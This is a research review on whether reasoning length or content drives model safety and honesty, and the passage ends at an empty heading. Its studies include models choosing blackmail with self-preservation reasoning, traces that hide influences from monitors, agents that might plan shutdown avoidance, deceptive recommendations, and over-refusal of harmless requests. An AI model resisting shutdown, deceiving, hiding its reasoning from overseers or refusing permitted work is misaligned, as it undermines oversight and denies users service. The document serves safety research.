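Holding difficulty constant can show that safety changes when a model reasons for longer, but not that the written reasoning caused the change. In *Think Before You Lie*, Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues (2026) found that models recommended honesty more often after reasoning, and generally more often the longer they reasoned. But a second model that read the reasoning often failed to predict the recommendations, so the researchers doubt that the content of the reasoning fully explains its effect.

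### Dilemmas with a price on honesty

Yuan and colleagues wrote a set of dilemmas called DoubleBind. In one, a manager praises someone for an analysis that a teammate produced. The person can correct the manager or accept the praise, and telling the truth costs them a raise of $1,000 to $100,000. The researchers also took honesty dilemmas from an existing collection, DailyDilemmas, and added similar costs.

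The study tested six open models of 4 to 30 billion parameters from the Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Olmo 3 families. In the baseline condition, the model had to choose option A or B immediately. In the reasoning condition, it was prompted to deliberate before deciding, either for 1, 4, 16 or 64 sentences or with no length specified. The honesty score was the probability that the model assigned to the letter of the honest option. This score did not require anyone to grade the reasoning traces, so longer traces could not look worse merely because they gave a grader more text in which to find problems.

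Without reasoning, the models favoured honesty in about 80% of cases, and less often when honesty required a greater sacrifice. Reasoning could therefore change at most about a fifth of cases from deception to honesty. It also changed some from honesty to deception, but the net effect favoured honesty in all three model families. Reasoning made Google's Gemini 3 Flash more honest too, but the difference between low, medium and high effort was negligible. The evidence that reasoning for longer increases honesty, beyond the effect of reasoning at all, therefore comes only from the smaller open models.

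In cases where reasoning changed the answer, asking the model to deliberate was often enough to shift it towards honesty before it had written a token. That part of the benefit therefore came from the prompt rather than the written reasoning. The study also measured only what the model recommended, so it doesn't show how the model would act.

### Predicting the choice from the trace

To test whether the traces supported the final choice, the researchers gave Gemini 3 Flash traces from the largest Gemma model, half of which led to honest recommendations and half to deceptive ones. They cut each trace just before it revealed the decision, leaving an average of about 1,000 words. Gemini correctly identified the decision for 97% of the traces that led to honesty but only 53% of those that led to deception.

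Yuan and colleagues describe the 53% as no better than chance, but that is the wrong comparison. Gemini predicted deception for 53% of the deceptive traces and only 3% of the honest ones. When it predicted deception, it was therefore right about 95% of the time:

53 / (53 + 3) = 0.95

The traces evidently contained a good deal of information about the choice, because a reader who ignored them would have predicted deception equally often in both groups. The result supports the narrower claim that almost half of the deceptive recommendations followed text that seemed to be leading to an honest one. In a cruder check, which kept the first 1,000 words even if they revealed the decision, Gemini identified 70% to 81% of the deceptive recommendations from three models.

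Gemma's choice can depend on its trace even when Gemini can't predict the choice from that trace. Many of Gemma's traces list the advantages and disadvantages of both options. The list may include the consideration that determines Gemma's choice, but Gemini may give it a different weight.

### Are dishonest answers less stable?

The researchers propose a different explanation, based on the model's internal state. This state is a long list of numbers, so it can be pictured as a point in a space with many dimensions. The model would answer honestly from some regions of that space and deceptively from others. In their account, the deceptive regions are smaller and more fragmented, so a small disturbance can push the point out of them. Each token moves the point, so a longer trace gives it more chances to leave a deceptive region and settle in an honest one.

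The researchers reworded the dilemmas, sampled five traces for each dilemma, and added random noise to the models' internal activity while they wrote. In all three tests, deceptive answers were more likely to change than honest ones.

Much of this asymmetry arises because honest answers are more common. Suppose a model answers 800 dilemmas honestly and 200 deceptively, and a second sample reverses 60 answers in each direction. Then 30% of the deceptive answers flip but only 7.5% of the honest ones. When the same prompts are sampled repeatedly, "deceptive, then honest" is as likely as "honest, then deceptive", so the expected number of reversals is the same in both directions. The rarer answer therefore has the higher flip rate, whatever the two answers are about.

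Nor would such flips make the model more honest. If a is the rate at which deceptive answers become honest and b is the reverse rate, repeated flipping settles at:

share of honest answers = a / (a + b)

With flip rates of 30% and 7.5%, the share of honest answers stays at 80%. To explain a rise, the researchers would have to show that a disturbance moves more dilemmas towards honesty than away from it, which flip rates alone don't show.

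The noise test could in principle do so, because it compares disturbed answers with undisturbed ones. But noise mostly had no significant effect when the model answered without reasoning. Yuan and colleagues suggest this is because noise accumulates over a trace. Noise also changes the words the model writes, so the test can't separate the effect of the internal space's shape from the effect of the reasoning's content.

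In another test, the researchers interrupted the reasoning trace after every sentence and made the model choose an answer. They used equal numbers of traces that ended in honesty and in deception. The model kept to an honest answer for more consecutive sentences than to a deceptive one. This is better evidence that honesty is more stable, though the arguments in the text could be causing that stability.

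The most direct test of the geometry was to gradually blend the final internal states of two traces that ended in the same kind of answer. If the region is connected, the model should give that kind of answer throughout the blend. The table shows how often it did when no noise was added.

| Model | Between two honest answers | Between two deceptive answers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 100% | 100% |
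| Gemma 3 12B | 100% | 84% |
| Qwen3 4B | 100% | 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 100% | 50% |

Two of the four models fit the account well. In the other two, a gap appeared only with added noise, and in Qwen3 4B it was small enough to be due to chance. These results make it plausible that some models represent deception in scattered regions, but they do not establish that this is why longer reasoning made the models more honest.

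### What faithfulness means and how researchers test it

A trace is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) divides faithfulness into three requirements. The trace must be enough to determine the answer, it must include everything in the prompt that affected the answer, and changing the trace must change the answer. Researchers usually test only one or two of these at a time.

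| Test | Procedure | Sign of a faithful trace | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting short | End the trace early and ask for an answer | The answer changes | The cut itself may disturb the model |
| Inserting an error | Alter one step and let the model continue | The answer changes | The model may notice and correct the error |
| Replacing | Supply a different trace | The answer changes | Bad text may mislead a model that needed no trace |
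| Adding a hint | Put a suggested answer in the prompt | The trace mentions a hint that changed the answer | The test covers only planted influences |

The first two tests follow *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023). That study used a 175-billion-parameter assistant that predated reasoning models and whose traces averaged four sentences. The trace changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, and more than 60% of the time on algebra problems. Inserting errors into the traces produced almost the same ranking of tasks. Paraphrasing the traces barely affected accuracy, which suggests that their wording carried no hidden useful information. Replacing the trace with meaningless filler brought no gain. A smaller model relied on its trace more than the large one did on seven of the eight tasks, probably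 because the large one could more often answer without it.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) repeated the error test on newer models at a much larger scale. They took questions that Gemma-2-9B had answered correctly, corrupted one step of its reasoning, and made the model continue from there.

| Question set | Model's normal accuracy | Corrupted traces that led to a wrong answer |
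|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics | 86.5% | 3.9% |
| General knowledge | 74.8% | 22.3% |
| Hard reasoning | 57.9% | 40.9% |

Jia and Mu conclude that traces determine the answer on hard tasks but not on easy ones. They attribute almost all the variation to the task and very little to the kind of error. But the kind of error seemed to matter in their multistep arithmetic tests, where changing a number produced a wrong answer 64.5% of the time and errors expressed in words did so in no more than 24.2% of cases. A weaker model may also follow an error because it can't recognise it, even if it doesn't need the trace to reach the right answer.

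The position of the error also matters. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, corrupted the last third of worked solutions to grade-school problems. A small Qwen model's accuracy fell by 76 percentage points when the solution ended by stating its answer, but by only 4 when Garcia first removed that statement, so the model had mostly been copying the stated answer. Qwen's 32-billion-parameter model almost never copied a wrong answer placed after correct reasoning, so the problem may be less severe in larger models.

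Handwritten edits can also understate the effect of a trace. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) compared handwritten sentences with sentences that the model produced when resampled from the same point. In scenarios that invite blackmail, a handwritten sentence of doubt or ethical concern changed the outcome little, because the model often ignored text that didn't fit. Resampled sentences with the same meaning had much larger effects. The researchers also removed sentences from traces that led to blackmail, resampling until the idea did not return. Removing statements about self-preservation had almost no effect on the decision, while removing plans had a larger effect. An alarming statement about self-preservation may therefore be a poor guide to why a model acted.

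### Hints that the trace leaves out

The hint test checks whether a trace omits something that influenced the answer. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) recounts that Chen and colleagues (2025) added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces, which omitted the hint, were longer than faithful ones, so a longer trace is not necessarily more complete.

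Young tested 12 open reasoning models, including several from late 2025 and early 2026, with the same kinds of hint. Acknowledgement rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. The exact rates are uncertain because three ways of classifying the same responses gave overall results that differed by up to 12.9 points.

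A trace that omits a hint can still be influenced by it. Macar and colleagues took 40 traces in which a small R1 model had followed a hint without mentioning it, and transplanted them into prompts with no hint. The more of the trace they transplanted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The hint had biased many small steps, such as which fact to recall, and those steps led to the answer. Such a trace is unfaithful because it omits the hint, but it still helps cause the answer. Researchers studying reasoning length mainly need to know whether the trace affects the answer, while someone monitoring the model also needs the trace to be complete.

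### When the model settles its answer

Researchers look for early decisions with probes, small classifiers trained to predict a model's final answer from its internal activity. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used them on DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B. On general knowledge questions, the probes could predict the final answer from near the start of the trace, long before a model reading the text could. On doctoral-level science questions, they were much less accurate at first and improved as the reasoning progressed. Stopping once a probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on the general knowledge questions and 30% on the science questions with similar accuracy, so most of the text on the easier questions made little difference to accuracy.

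A model's decision to use a tool can also be predicted before it writes any reasoning. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) showed this for two small reasoning models in *Therefore I am. I Think*. Their probes of the models' internal activity scored above 0.9 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding the internal pattern associated with tool use reversed the decision in up to 79% of cases in one test. In one example, a user asked for a song, but the only available tool set the volume. The model normally declined to use it. With the pattern added, the model wrote an argument for setting the volume to 100 and then did so.

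That intervention continued while the model reasoned, so it doesn't show that the state before the trace was enough to fix the decision. It also usually made the traces longer. A hidden influence can therefore both lengthen the reasoning and change the action, and a within-question comparison cannot remove this kind of confounder.

The evidence is mixed on whether the trace drives refusals. Ri and colleagues predicted refusals from the first token of the trace and found that passages of apparent deliberation had little influence on the outcome. But *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* reports that fixing a particular trace made a model's decision much less variable, so different traces for the same prompt must lead to different decisions. These findings can both be true if the prompt determines the decision in most cases and the trace affects it in borderline ones.

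*Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) describes poorly aligned reasoning models whose internal signal for refusal stayed high through most of the reasoning and then dropped sharply over the last few tokens, so a probe placed halfway through would have predicted the wrong outcome. Cutting the reasoning short reduced the drop and led to more refusals. In *Why2Speak* (2026), where a model had to decide whether to intervene, the decision also became readable only near the end of the reasoning.

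A probe that appears to detect a model's decision may also just be detecting a word the model is about to write. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, examined Qwen3.5-4B just before it named a wrong candidate in a puzzle that it went on to solve. One probe identified the candidate the model was about to name 96.6% of the time. Another identified the final answer only 22.1% of the time, close to chance. The problem isn't universal, since in a different model and task the final answer was easier to decode than the next candidate.

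Even if an early prediction is valid, the written reasoning may still drive the answer. Before a model starts writing, a probe might predict that it will multiply two numbers correctly, even though the model can't do so without writing out the steps. The prompt can determine the reasoning, which in turn determines the answer.

### What this means for studies of length

If a model settles its answer after four sentences, the next sixty can't be the reason for it. An experimenter can look for this by asking for the answer at several points, as in this invented example:

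| When the model must answer | Honest recommendations |
|---|---|
| Before any request to reason | 80% |
| After the request, before any reasoning | 85% |
| After 4 sentences | 89% |
| After 64 sentences | 90% |

The total gain is 10 points, of which the request accounts for 5, the first four sentences for 4, and the remaining sixty for 1. An experimenter who compared only no reasoning with 64 sentences would attribute all 10 points to length. The experimenter should also count reversals in each direction, because over 100 dilemmas the last point could come from 1 change towards honesty, or from 11 changes towards it and 10 away from it.

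Agreement between early and final answers needs a baseline too. If 80% of early answers and 90% of final ones are honest, they will match 74% of the time even if they are unrelated:

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

If the trace does drive the answer, its content may matter more than its length. Researchers can test this by transplanting traces between runs of the same prompt. If a short trace that mentions the teammate's interests leads to honest answers as reliably as a long one, and a long trace that never mentions them does not, then considering those interests is what makes the difference. Extra length would help only by making the model more likely to consider them.

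### Tasks that need written reasoning

The strongest reply to doubts about whether written reasoning drives the answer is that some tasks are too hard for a model to do without writing out its reasoning, so part of the computation has to happen in the text. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) credits Emmons and colleagues (2025) and Sydney Von Arx (2025) with observing that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to perform well.

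In *Correlation or Causation*, replacing GPT-4's reasoning steps with random ones cut its accuracy on multiplication from 81.6% to 4.0% but left its accuracy on addition almost unchanged at 99.4%. GPT-4 evidently depended on the steps for multiplication, the harder task. But random steps also cut DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on addition from 99.6% to 27.8%, and bad steps can mislead a model that may not have needed any. Testing a model with no reasoning is a better way to establish whether it needs the steps.

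By that standard, many safety decisions don't require a trace. Recognising a plain request for a weapon, for example, is closer to recalling a fact than to multiplying large numbers. Without writing a trace, the models in Yuan and colleagues' study favoured honesty in about 80% of dilemmas, and SafeChain's models refused most harmful requests when the software gave them an empty trace.

Other safety decisions involve several steps. A model may have to piece together a harmful request from fragments of a long text, work out which conflicting instruction has priority, or trace the consequences of a command before running it. Longer reasoning could plausibly improve these decisions by completing the necessary steps, and a trace that omitted those steps would probably make the decisions worse.

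An agent may also need a reasoning trace to carry out an action but not to choose it. For example, it may have to write down a complicated plan for avoiding shutdown, which a monitor could detect. Its inclination to avoid shutdown could still come from the prompt or its training, without any argument in the text. Longer reasoning might then make the agent better at resisting shutdown without making it more willing to try.

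## Verbose reasoning and forced first words: separating length from content

A longer reasoning trace usually contains more arguments as well as more tokens, and either could make the answer safer or less safe. Researchers have tried to separate these two effects by comparing long and short traces that follow the same plan, by padding traces with meaningless text, and by forcing the first word. They have tested these methods on mathematics, programming and logic, but not on safety.

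### Long and short traces with the same plan

In June 2026, Wenlong Wang and Fergal Reid published *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, which compares reasoning traces that models wrote without any pressure on length. They sampled many responses to each question from 25 models, then looked for pairs that followed the same plan but in which one response was at least 1.5 times as long as the other.

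A language model judged whether the two traces had matching plans, with the numbers in both hidden. Claude Opus 4.8 then rejudged the pairs that could change the result. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the longer trace was right on competition math problems.

| Models | First judge | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Models DeepSeek trained to imitate R1 | +1.9 | +3.2 |
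| Other reasoning models | −0.5 | −0.7 |
| Models not trained to reason | +0.4 | −2.4 |

For most reasoning models, the extra tokens made almost no difference. Length had looked harmful without the pairing. In one small Qwen model, the correlation between length and accuracy went from −0.25 to about zero once the plan was held fixed. The choice of judge did matter for models not trained to reason, reversing the sign of the effect.

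Wang and Reid also had a model label what each longer trace added, without telling it which trace was right. Restating and elaborating were no more common when the longer trace was right than when it was wrong. Checking was more common when the longer trace was right, and this difference is the main evidence for their conclusion that content matters and length does not. It also means the pairs did not hold content completely fixed, since two traces can share a plan while only one includes a check of the result.

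Pairing traces by plan also excludes any benefit of longer reasoning that comes from changing the plan. This would be a serious problem in a safety test, because a model's plan for a harmful request usually includes whether to comply. Two traces with the same plan would nearly always have the same outcome, and length would seem not to matter even if longer reasoning often changed the model's decision. A safety study would have to match traces on something that leaves the decision open, such as which facts about the request they mention.

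### Why asking for more words changes the arguments

Many studies prompt a model to reason for longer. Wang and Reid object that such a prompt changes the content of the model's traces as well as their length. A model asked for 1,000 words of reasoning about mixing cleaning products, instead of 200, might start to consider who is asking, and this could change its answer even if the extra length did not.

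Rewriting a finished trace avoids this but produces an unnatural trace. In a pilot test, Wang and Reid checked whether a model would have written the wordy rewrites itself, and the model rejected the first token of all 335. They still used rewrites in a second experiment, which held the facts, steps and intermediate values fixed. Wordier versions typically raised accuracy by 1 to 4 points, though many of the individual results could be due to chance. The gain depended on which model did the rewriting, so Wang and Reid attribute it to the quality of the prose.

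### Filler tokens

Filler tokens are meaningless text, such as a row of dots or the numbers from 1 to 100, placed before the answer. A language model performs a fixed amount of computation for each token, so filler gives it more computation without adding any reasoning. If filler improved answers as much as reasoning does, the content of the reasoning would not matter.

Early results suggested that ordinary models could not benefit from filler. Lanham and colleagues (2023) found no gain from it. *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) showed that a model could solve two hard algorithmic tasks with dots in place of reasoning, but only after training designed for that purpose.

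Wang and Reid tested how filler affects the accuracy of six open models on grade-school mathematics. They gave each model a correct but very short trace of about 19 words, the same trace padded to about 119 words with irrelevant prose, or a fuller trace of about 139 words. Padding changed accuracy by between −2.5 and +4.9 points. In every model, accuracy was higher with the fuller trace than with the padded one, by 2.1 to 24.7 points. Wang and Reid write in their abstract that filler recovered none of the benefit of longer reasoning. This is slightly too strong, because filler recovered about a sixth of the benefit in Mistral-7B.

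Some larger models do benefit from filler text. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer competition problems without reasoning. Counting to 300 before the answer raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.2% to 51.0%, and 300 words of dummy Latin worked equally well. GPT-4.1 gained less than a percentage point. On a set of arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 53.2% to 31.8%.

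Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, tested 13 models and found that the benefit of filler depends on the model, the task and the type of filler. Counting to 100 raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on four-digit multiplication from 71.8% to 81.8%. It raised DeepSeek V3.2's accuracy on multiplication by 7.3 points but did not help it with nested arithmetic. Lists of animals or fruit cut Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on multiplication from about 90% to almost zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones.

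Filler can give a model room for computation, but it can also act as a cue that changes how the model responds. When Baherwani and colleagues prevented the filler positions in a Qwen model from attending to the question, filler still improved the model's multiplication, so the gain could not have come from computation about the question at those positions.

In other cases, models do compute during the filler. In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer (2026) copied two open models' internal states at the filler positions from one question to another, and the answers switched accordingly. Such computation can also help a model follow an instruction that the visible text never mentions. Baherwani and colleagues told Opus 4.5 to reply "N/A" whenever the product of two numbers was odd. It did so for 33.5% of odd products without filler and 44.5% with filler, and it remained as accurate on even products.

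### Adding filler to a safety test

A filler condition would show how much of a change in safety comes from the extra tokens and how much from what they say. Researchers would take short and long traces that a model wrote for the same prompt, then add filler to the end of the short one until the lengths matched. The results might look like this invented example:

| Before the answer | Tokens | Safe answers |
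|---|---|---|
| Short trace | 300 | 70% |
| Short trace and filler | 900 | 71% |
| Long trace | 900 | 78% |

The filler adds 1 point, and the long trace of the same length adds another 7, so most of the benefit would come from the trace's content.

Adding a condition with only ten filler tokens would help show whether the filler itself acts as a cue, since ten tokens provide little computation. If ten tokens changed safety as much as 600 did, the model would probably be reacting to the presence of filler. The researchers should also test the same model on arithmetic problems with filler. If filler doesn't help there either, the model may be unable to use it, and a null result on safety wouldn't show whether extra computation matters.

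### First words that lengthen reasoning

The first word of a reasoning trace can greatly affect its length. *Controlling Thinking Speed in Reasoning Models* (2025) reported that the shortest responses tended to begin with "To" or "First" and the longest with "Okay" or "Alright". This pattern alone doesn't show that the first word causes the difference, since models may start with "Okay" more often on questions that need more reasoning.

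Liu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond the Opening* by forcing the first word. They made three small models trained on R1's output each start their traces for the same question with each of the four words. The table gives the average number of reasoning tokens for two of the words.

| Model | Programming: "First" | Programming: "Okay" | Logic: "First" | Logic: "Okay" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
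| R1-Qwen-1.5B | 2,910 | 3,717 | 291 | 1,679 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 1,622 | 2,797 | 283 | 926 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 1,655 | 2,633 | 250 | 993 |

"Okay" led to longer reasoning in every case. The gap was even wider on grade-school mathematics, where traces that opened with "To" or "First" continued for an average of 108 to 120 tokens after the first 50, while those that opened with "Okay" or "Alright" continued for an average of 1,139 to 1,609.

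The first word of a reasoning trace can affect its length even when the text right after that word stays the same. Liu and colleagues took mathematics traces that began with "Okay" or "Alright", replaced that word with "To", and kept the next 199 tokens. The smallest model then wrote about 420 further tokens, compared with 1,461 after the original word, and its accuracy fell only from 88.6% to 86.3%. The researchers traced much of the effect to a few later positions where the model's next word depended heavily on the first. When they stopped the model from reading the first word at those positions, the difference in length between traces starting with "First" and "Okay" shrank by 51% to 96% on two sets of mathematics problems.

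### Using the first word as an instrument

An experimenter could choose the first word at random and use it as an instrumental variable to estimate how length affects safety, like the requested effort level in the earlier estimate. The experimenter would change only one visible word, whereas a provider's effort setting may change many things at once.

Suppose researchers run a set of borderline prompts many times, choosing "Okay" or "First" by coin toss. Traces that open with "Okay" average 900 tokens and lead to safe answers 80% of the time. Those that open with "First" average 500 tokens and lead to safe answers 84% of the time. Then:

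effect per token = (80 − 84) / (900 − 500) = −0.01 percentage points

The model becomes one percentage point less safe for every 100 extra tokens. Prompt difficulty cannot explain this result, because a coin toss chose the first word independently of the prompt. If the first words don't cause early confusion, then confusion that lengthens a response cannot explain the result either, because it would be equally common after both words.

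The estimate needs a lot of data. Even with 1,000 independent responses per forced first word, its 95% confidence interval would run from about 0.2 to 1.8 points per 100 tokens. The estimate also includes the effect of any arguments in the reasoning that these words produce, so it would not show whether the same number of meaningless tokens would do the same harm.

### When the first word affects safety directly

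An instrument must change the suspected cause and affect the outcome only through that cause. *Mining Causality* (2024) points out that data can confirm the first condition but not the second. *IV Co-Scientist* (2026) gives the example of rainfall, which researchers used to estimate how war affects a country's progress. Later work cast doubt on this because rainfall can affect progress directly.

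"Okay" may have a similar problem. It can express agreement, which might push a model towards complying before it has written anything else. If the word has a direct effect on safety, the calculation attributes it to length:

estimated effect = true effect of length + direct effect of the word / difference in length

Suppose "Okay" itself lowers the safe rate by 3 points and the 400 extra tokens lower it by 1. Attributing the whole 4-point drop to length gives an estimate of 1 point per 100 tokens, four times the true figure of 0.25. The error would be larger if the forced first words produced a smaller difference in length.

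The forced first word may also change the kind of reasoning that follows. Nguyen, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?*, found that "Okay" and "Alright" made R1-trained models check their work and revisit earlier steps. This made them more accurate on mathematics but could make them less accurate on simple factual questions. A trace with repeated checking may differ in safety from an equally long one without it.

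The opening of a trace can affect refusals. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* studied two of the models that Liu and colleagues used. For one harmful request, the Llama model complied almost every time when its first sentence presented the task as something it was trying to work out, but refused all 15 times when the sentence noted that someone was asking. Both sentences began with "Okay", so this doesn't show that the first word matters by itself. A forced first word could still change which of these sentences the model writes.

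Ri and colleagues found that in four other open models, the first word of the trace barely predicted whether the model would refuse. This is only weak reassurance, because the first word can't predict refusal if a model always starts with the same one. One model's score was exactly at chance with no variation between tests, which is what an unchanging first word would produce.

### Testing the assumption

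The simplest check is to compare words that lead to similar lengths. When Liu and colleagues swapped "Okay" or "Alright" into short mathematics traces after 50 tokens, the smallest model wrote another 744 and 735 tokens on average, respectively. If such words affect safety only through length, they should produce almost the same safe rate. A clear difference would rule this out, but similar rates would not prove it, because both words might express agreement and so affect safety in the same way.

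Researchers could also close the trace right after the forced word and request an answer. All the traces would then be one word long, so any difference in safety would come from the word itself. This would miss any effect that develops in the sentences that follow. Swapping the first word after 200 tokens, as Liu and colleagues did, would keep those early sentences the same.

*Compared to What?* (2026) suggests comparing the effect of any change of wording with the effect of rewording that ought not to matter. Researchers could force several harmless openings that leave length unchanged and measure how much the safe rate varies. If the rate often varies by 4 points, the 4-point gap in the worked example is weak evidence about length.

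### What safety studies would still have to show

To use the first-word method, researchers would need to show that the first word changes reasoning length on safety prompts, and in models other than three small ones trained on R1's output. A model may refuse a plain request in two sentences whatever its first word is, in which case the method can't measure the effect of length. Researchers would also need to include harmless requests, as with any test of refusals.

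Results from mathematics may not predict the direction of an effect on safety. In Wang and Reid's experiment with supplied traces, wordier reasoning helped all four tested models on grade-school mathematics but made two of them less accurate on yes-or-no questions that need common sense. Many safety decisions, such as judging why someone is asking, seem closer to those questions than to arithmetic.

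Access is another obstacle, because forcing a first word or inserting filler into a trace requires control over the text the model is writing. Baherwani and colleagues could not write even the start of the answer, the simpler form of this control, for Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 or GPT-5.5. For now, outside researchers would mostly have to develop these tests on open models, and the companies would have to run them on their own closed models.

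## Comparisons between models trained to reason differently

Researchers can also compare different models, such as a reasoning model and a similar one that answers directly. This works on closed models, because researchers don't need to control the text a model is writing. But training a model to reason changes much more than the length of its traces, and most of these comparisons can't separate the effect of reasoning from the effects of the rest of the training.

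### What else differs between sibling models

Developers often build a reasoning model and a non-reasoning one from the same base model, which has learned to predict text but not yet to follow instructions or refuse requests. DeepSeek built R1 and V3 this way. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1 with two rounds of reinforcement learning. Late in the second round, a scoring model trained on 106,000 labelled examples rewarded R1 for safe responses. If R1 is safer than V3, the cause could be its reasoning, these rewards or other differences in the training data.

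The OLMo 3 family shows how much such differences can matter, because its developer released versions from several stages of training. Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) tested twelve of these versions in *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*. On one set of harmful requests, the finished reasoning model gave unsafe answers 15.3% of the time and the finished non-reasoning model 9.8%. But the non-reasoning model's rate was only 4.8% after its first stage of fine-tuning, so later training raised it by 5 points, almost as much as the gap between the two finished models. Five other versions were trained to reason by reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model. On a second set of requests, their unsafe rates ranged from 10.3% to 55.7%, depending on the tasks they were trained on.

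Some models can either reason or answer directly, so comparing the same model with reasoning on and off removes the differences in training. Latif and colleagues found that turning reasoning on in four small Qwen3 models raised the share of unsafe answers by 1.7 to 9.1 points, though the smallest rise could be due to chance. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) reports rises of 3.3 to 10.6 points in three Qwen3 models of 8 to 32 billion parameters.

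Neither test included harmless requests, so the extra unsafe answers may reflect a greater readiness to comply with all kinds of requests, as Ri and colleagues found in Qwen3-8B. In their four models, 70% to 97% of prompts had the same usual outcome with reasoning on and off. Turning reasoning on or off also compares some reasoning with none, rather than longer reasoning with shorter.

### Eighteen models, five families

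*When does chain-of-thought improve safety?* (2026) covers 18 models, including five pairs of reasoning and non-reasoning models. In each of three runs, the paired models received 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones that sound dangerous. The paper's measure is safety calibration:

calibration = share of harmful requests refused − share of harmless requests refused

A perfect model scores 1. A model that refuses everything scores 0, and so does one that refuses nothing.

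| Reasoning / non-reasoning model | Calibration | Difference (95% interval) | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 / V3 | 0.71 / 0.54 | +0.17 (0.10 to 0.25) | Later training, including safety rewards |
| QwQ 32B / Qwen 2.5 72B | 0.74 / 0.72 | +0.03 (−0.03 to 0.08) | Size and training |
| o4-mini / GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.47 / 0.83 | −0.36 (−0.43 to −0.30) | Separate product lines |
| Qwen3 235B Thinking / Instruct | 0.43 / 0.65 | −0.22 (−0.30 to −0.14) | Possibly later training |
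| Gemini 2.5 Flash / 2.0 Flash | 0.52 / 0.65 | −0.13 (−0.20 to −0.06) | Model generation |

The paper treats differences below 0.14 as too small to detect reliably with 100 prompts of each kind. By that standard, the reasoning model was better calibrated in one family, worse in two and not clearly different in two. The paper calls the Qwen3 pair its best-controlled comparison, saying the two models share a base model and a switch for reasoning. But Qwen also released separately trained Thinking and Instruct versions of this model in July 2025. If the study used those, this pair has the same problem as the others.

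Counting wrongful refusals changes the ranking substantially. o4-mini refused 96% of harmful requests, the third-highest rate among 17 models, but it also refused 49% of harmless ones, so it fell to sixteenth when both kinds of error were counted. Whether that makes it a worse model depends on how heavily each error is weighted. If answering a harmful request counts nine times as much as refusing a harmless one, o4-mini and GPT-4.1 Mini score about the same.

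R1's advantage may also be smaller in ordinary use. The main runs used a temperature of 0, which minimises randomness in the output. At a temperature of 0.7, R1 refused 28% of harmless requests instead of 14%, and its calibration fell to 0.60. The paper doesn't report the same test for V3. In another small test, which used harmless requests from real users, the reasoning model scored at least as well as its sibling in all five families, but with 25 prompts of each kind, the standard error was about 0.14.

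The paper offers an explanation based on what the traces contain. A language model sorted 2,844 traces by whether they weighed up the decision to refuse ("deliberative") or assessed the request but treated the decision as obvious ("assessment"). Models refused 81% of harmful requests after deliberative traces and 61% after assessment traces, which the paper treats as a warning sign about the second kind. But they also wrongly refused 19% of harmless requests after deliberative traces, compared with 3% after assessment traces. By the paper's own measure, the two kinds are close:

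deliberative: 0.81 − 0.19 = 0.62

assessment: 0.61 − 0.03 = 0.58

Most of the difference is therefore in how readily the models refused, not in how well they told the requests apart.

### Reinforcement learning or copied traces?

To find out where R1's advantage came from, the study tested R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, one of the R1 imitators from the SafeChain experiment. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) explains that DeepSeek trained this model on about 800,000 samples curated with R1 and did not run reinforcement learning on it directly. The distilled model refused 65% of harmful requests and R1 refused 85%, while both refused 8% of harmless ones. Calibration was therefore 0.57 for the distilled model and 0.77 for R1. The study concludes that R1's advantage requires reinforcement learning and that a model can't acquire it by imitating traces.

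This is weaker evidence than the paper's term "distillation experiment" suggests, because the researchers compared two existing models. R1 has 671 billion parameters and a different base model. The paper acknowledges the difference in size but notes that V3, which is as large as R1, scored only 0.55. That shows size isn't enough for good calibration, but not that a 32-billion-parameter model could have matched R1 with the right training.

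The smaller model's training samples are another problem. About three quarters of them were mathematics and programming, and *DeepSeek-R1* lists no safety category. R1 itself received explicit safety rewards. The smaller model may have refused less because it saw few examples of refusal, in which case the result is weak evidence about whether imitation can teach refusal.

In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned four reasoning models on 1,000 safe responses to harmful requests and 100 responses to harmless ones. Training on R1's ordinary safe responses lowered the average attack success rate from 59% to 41%. When they instead prompted R1 to assess risks first and refuse without considering ways to comply, training on those responses lowered the rate to 6%. Wrongful refusals rose from 2% to about 8%. Imitating well-chosen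 traces can therefore make a model much safer without reinforcement learning, though R1's own advantage may still have come from reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning isn't sufficient either. According to the 18-model paper, o4-mini and Qwen3 235B Thinking were probably trained with it too, yet they were the two worst-calibrated models. A proper test would train two copies of one model on the same safety prompts, one by imitation and one by reinforcement learning.

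### Telling models not to reason

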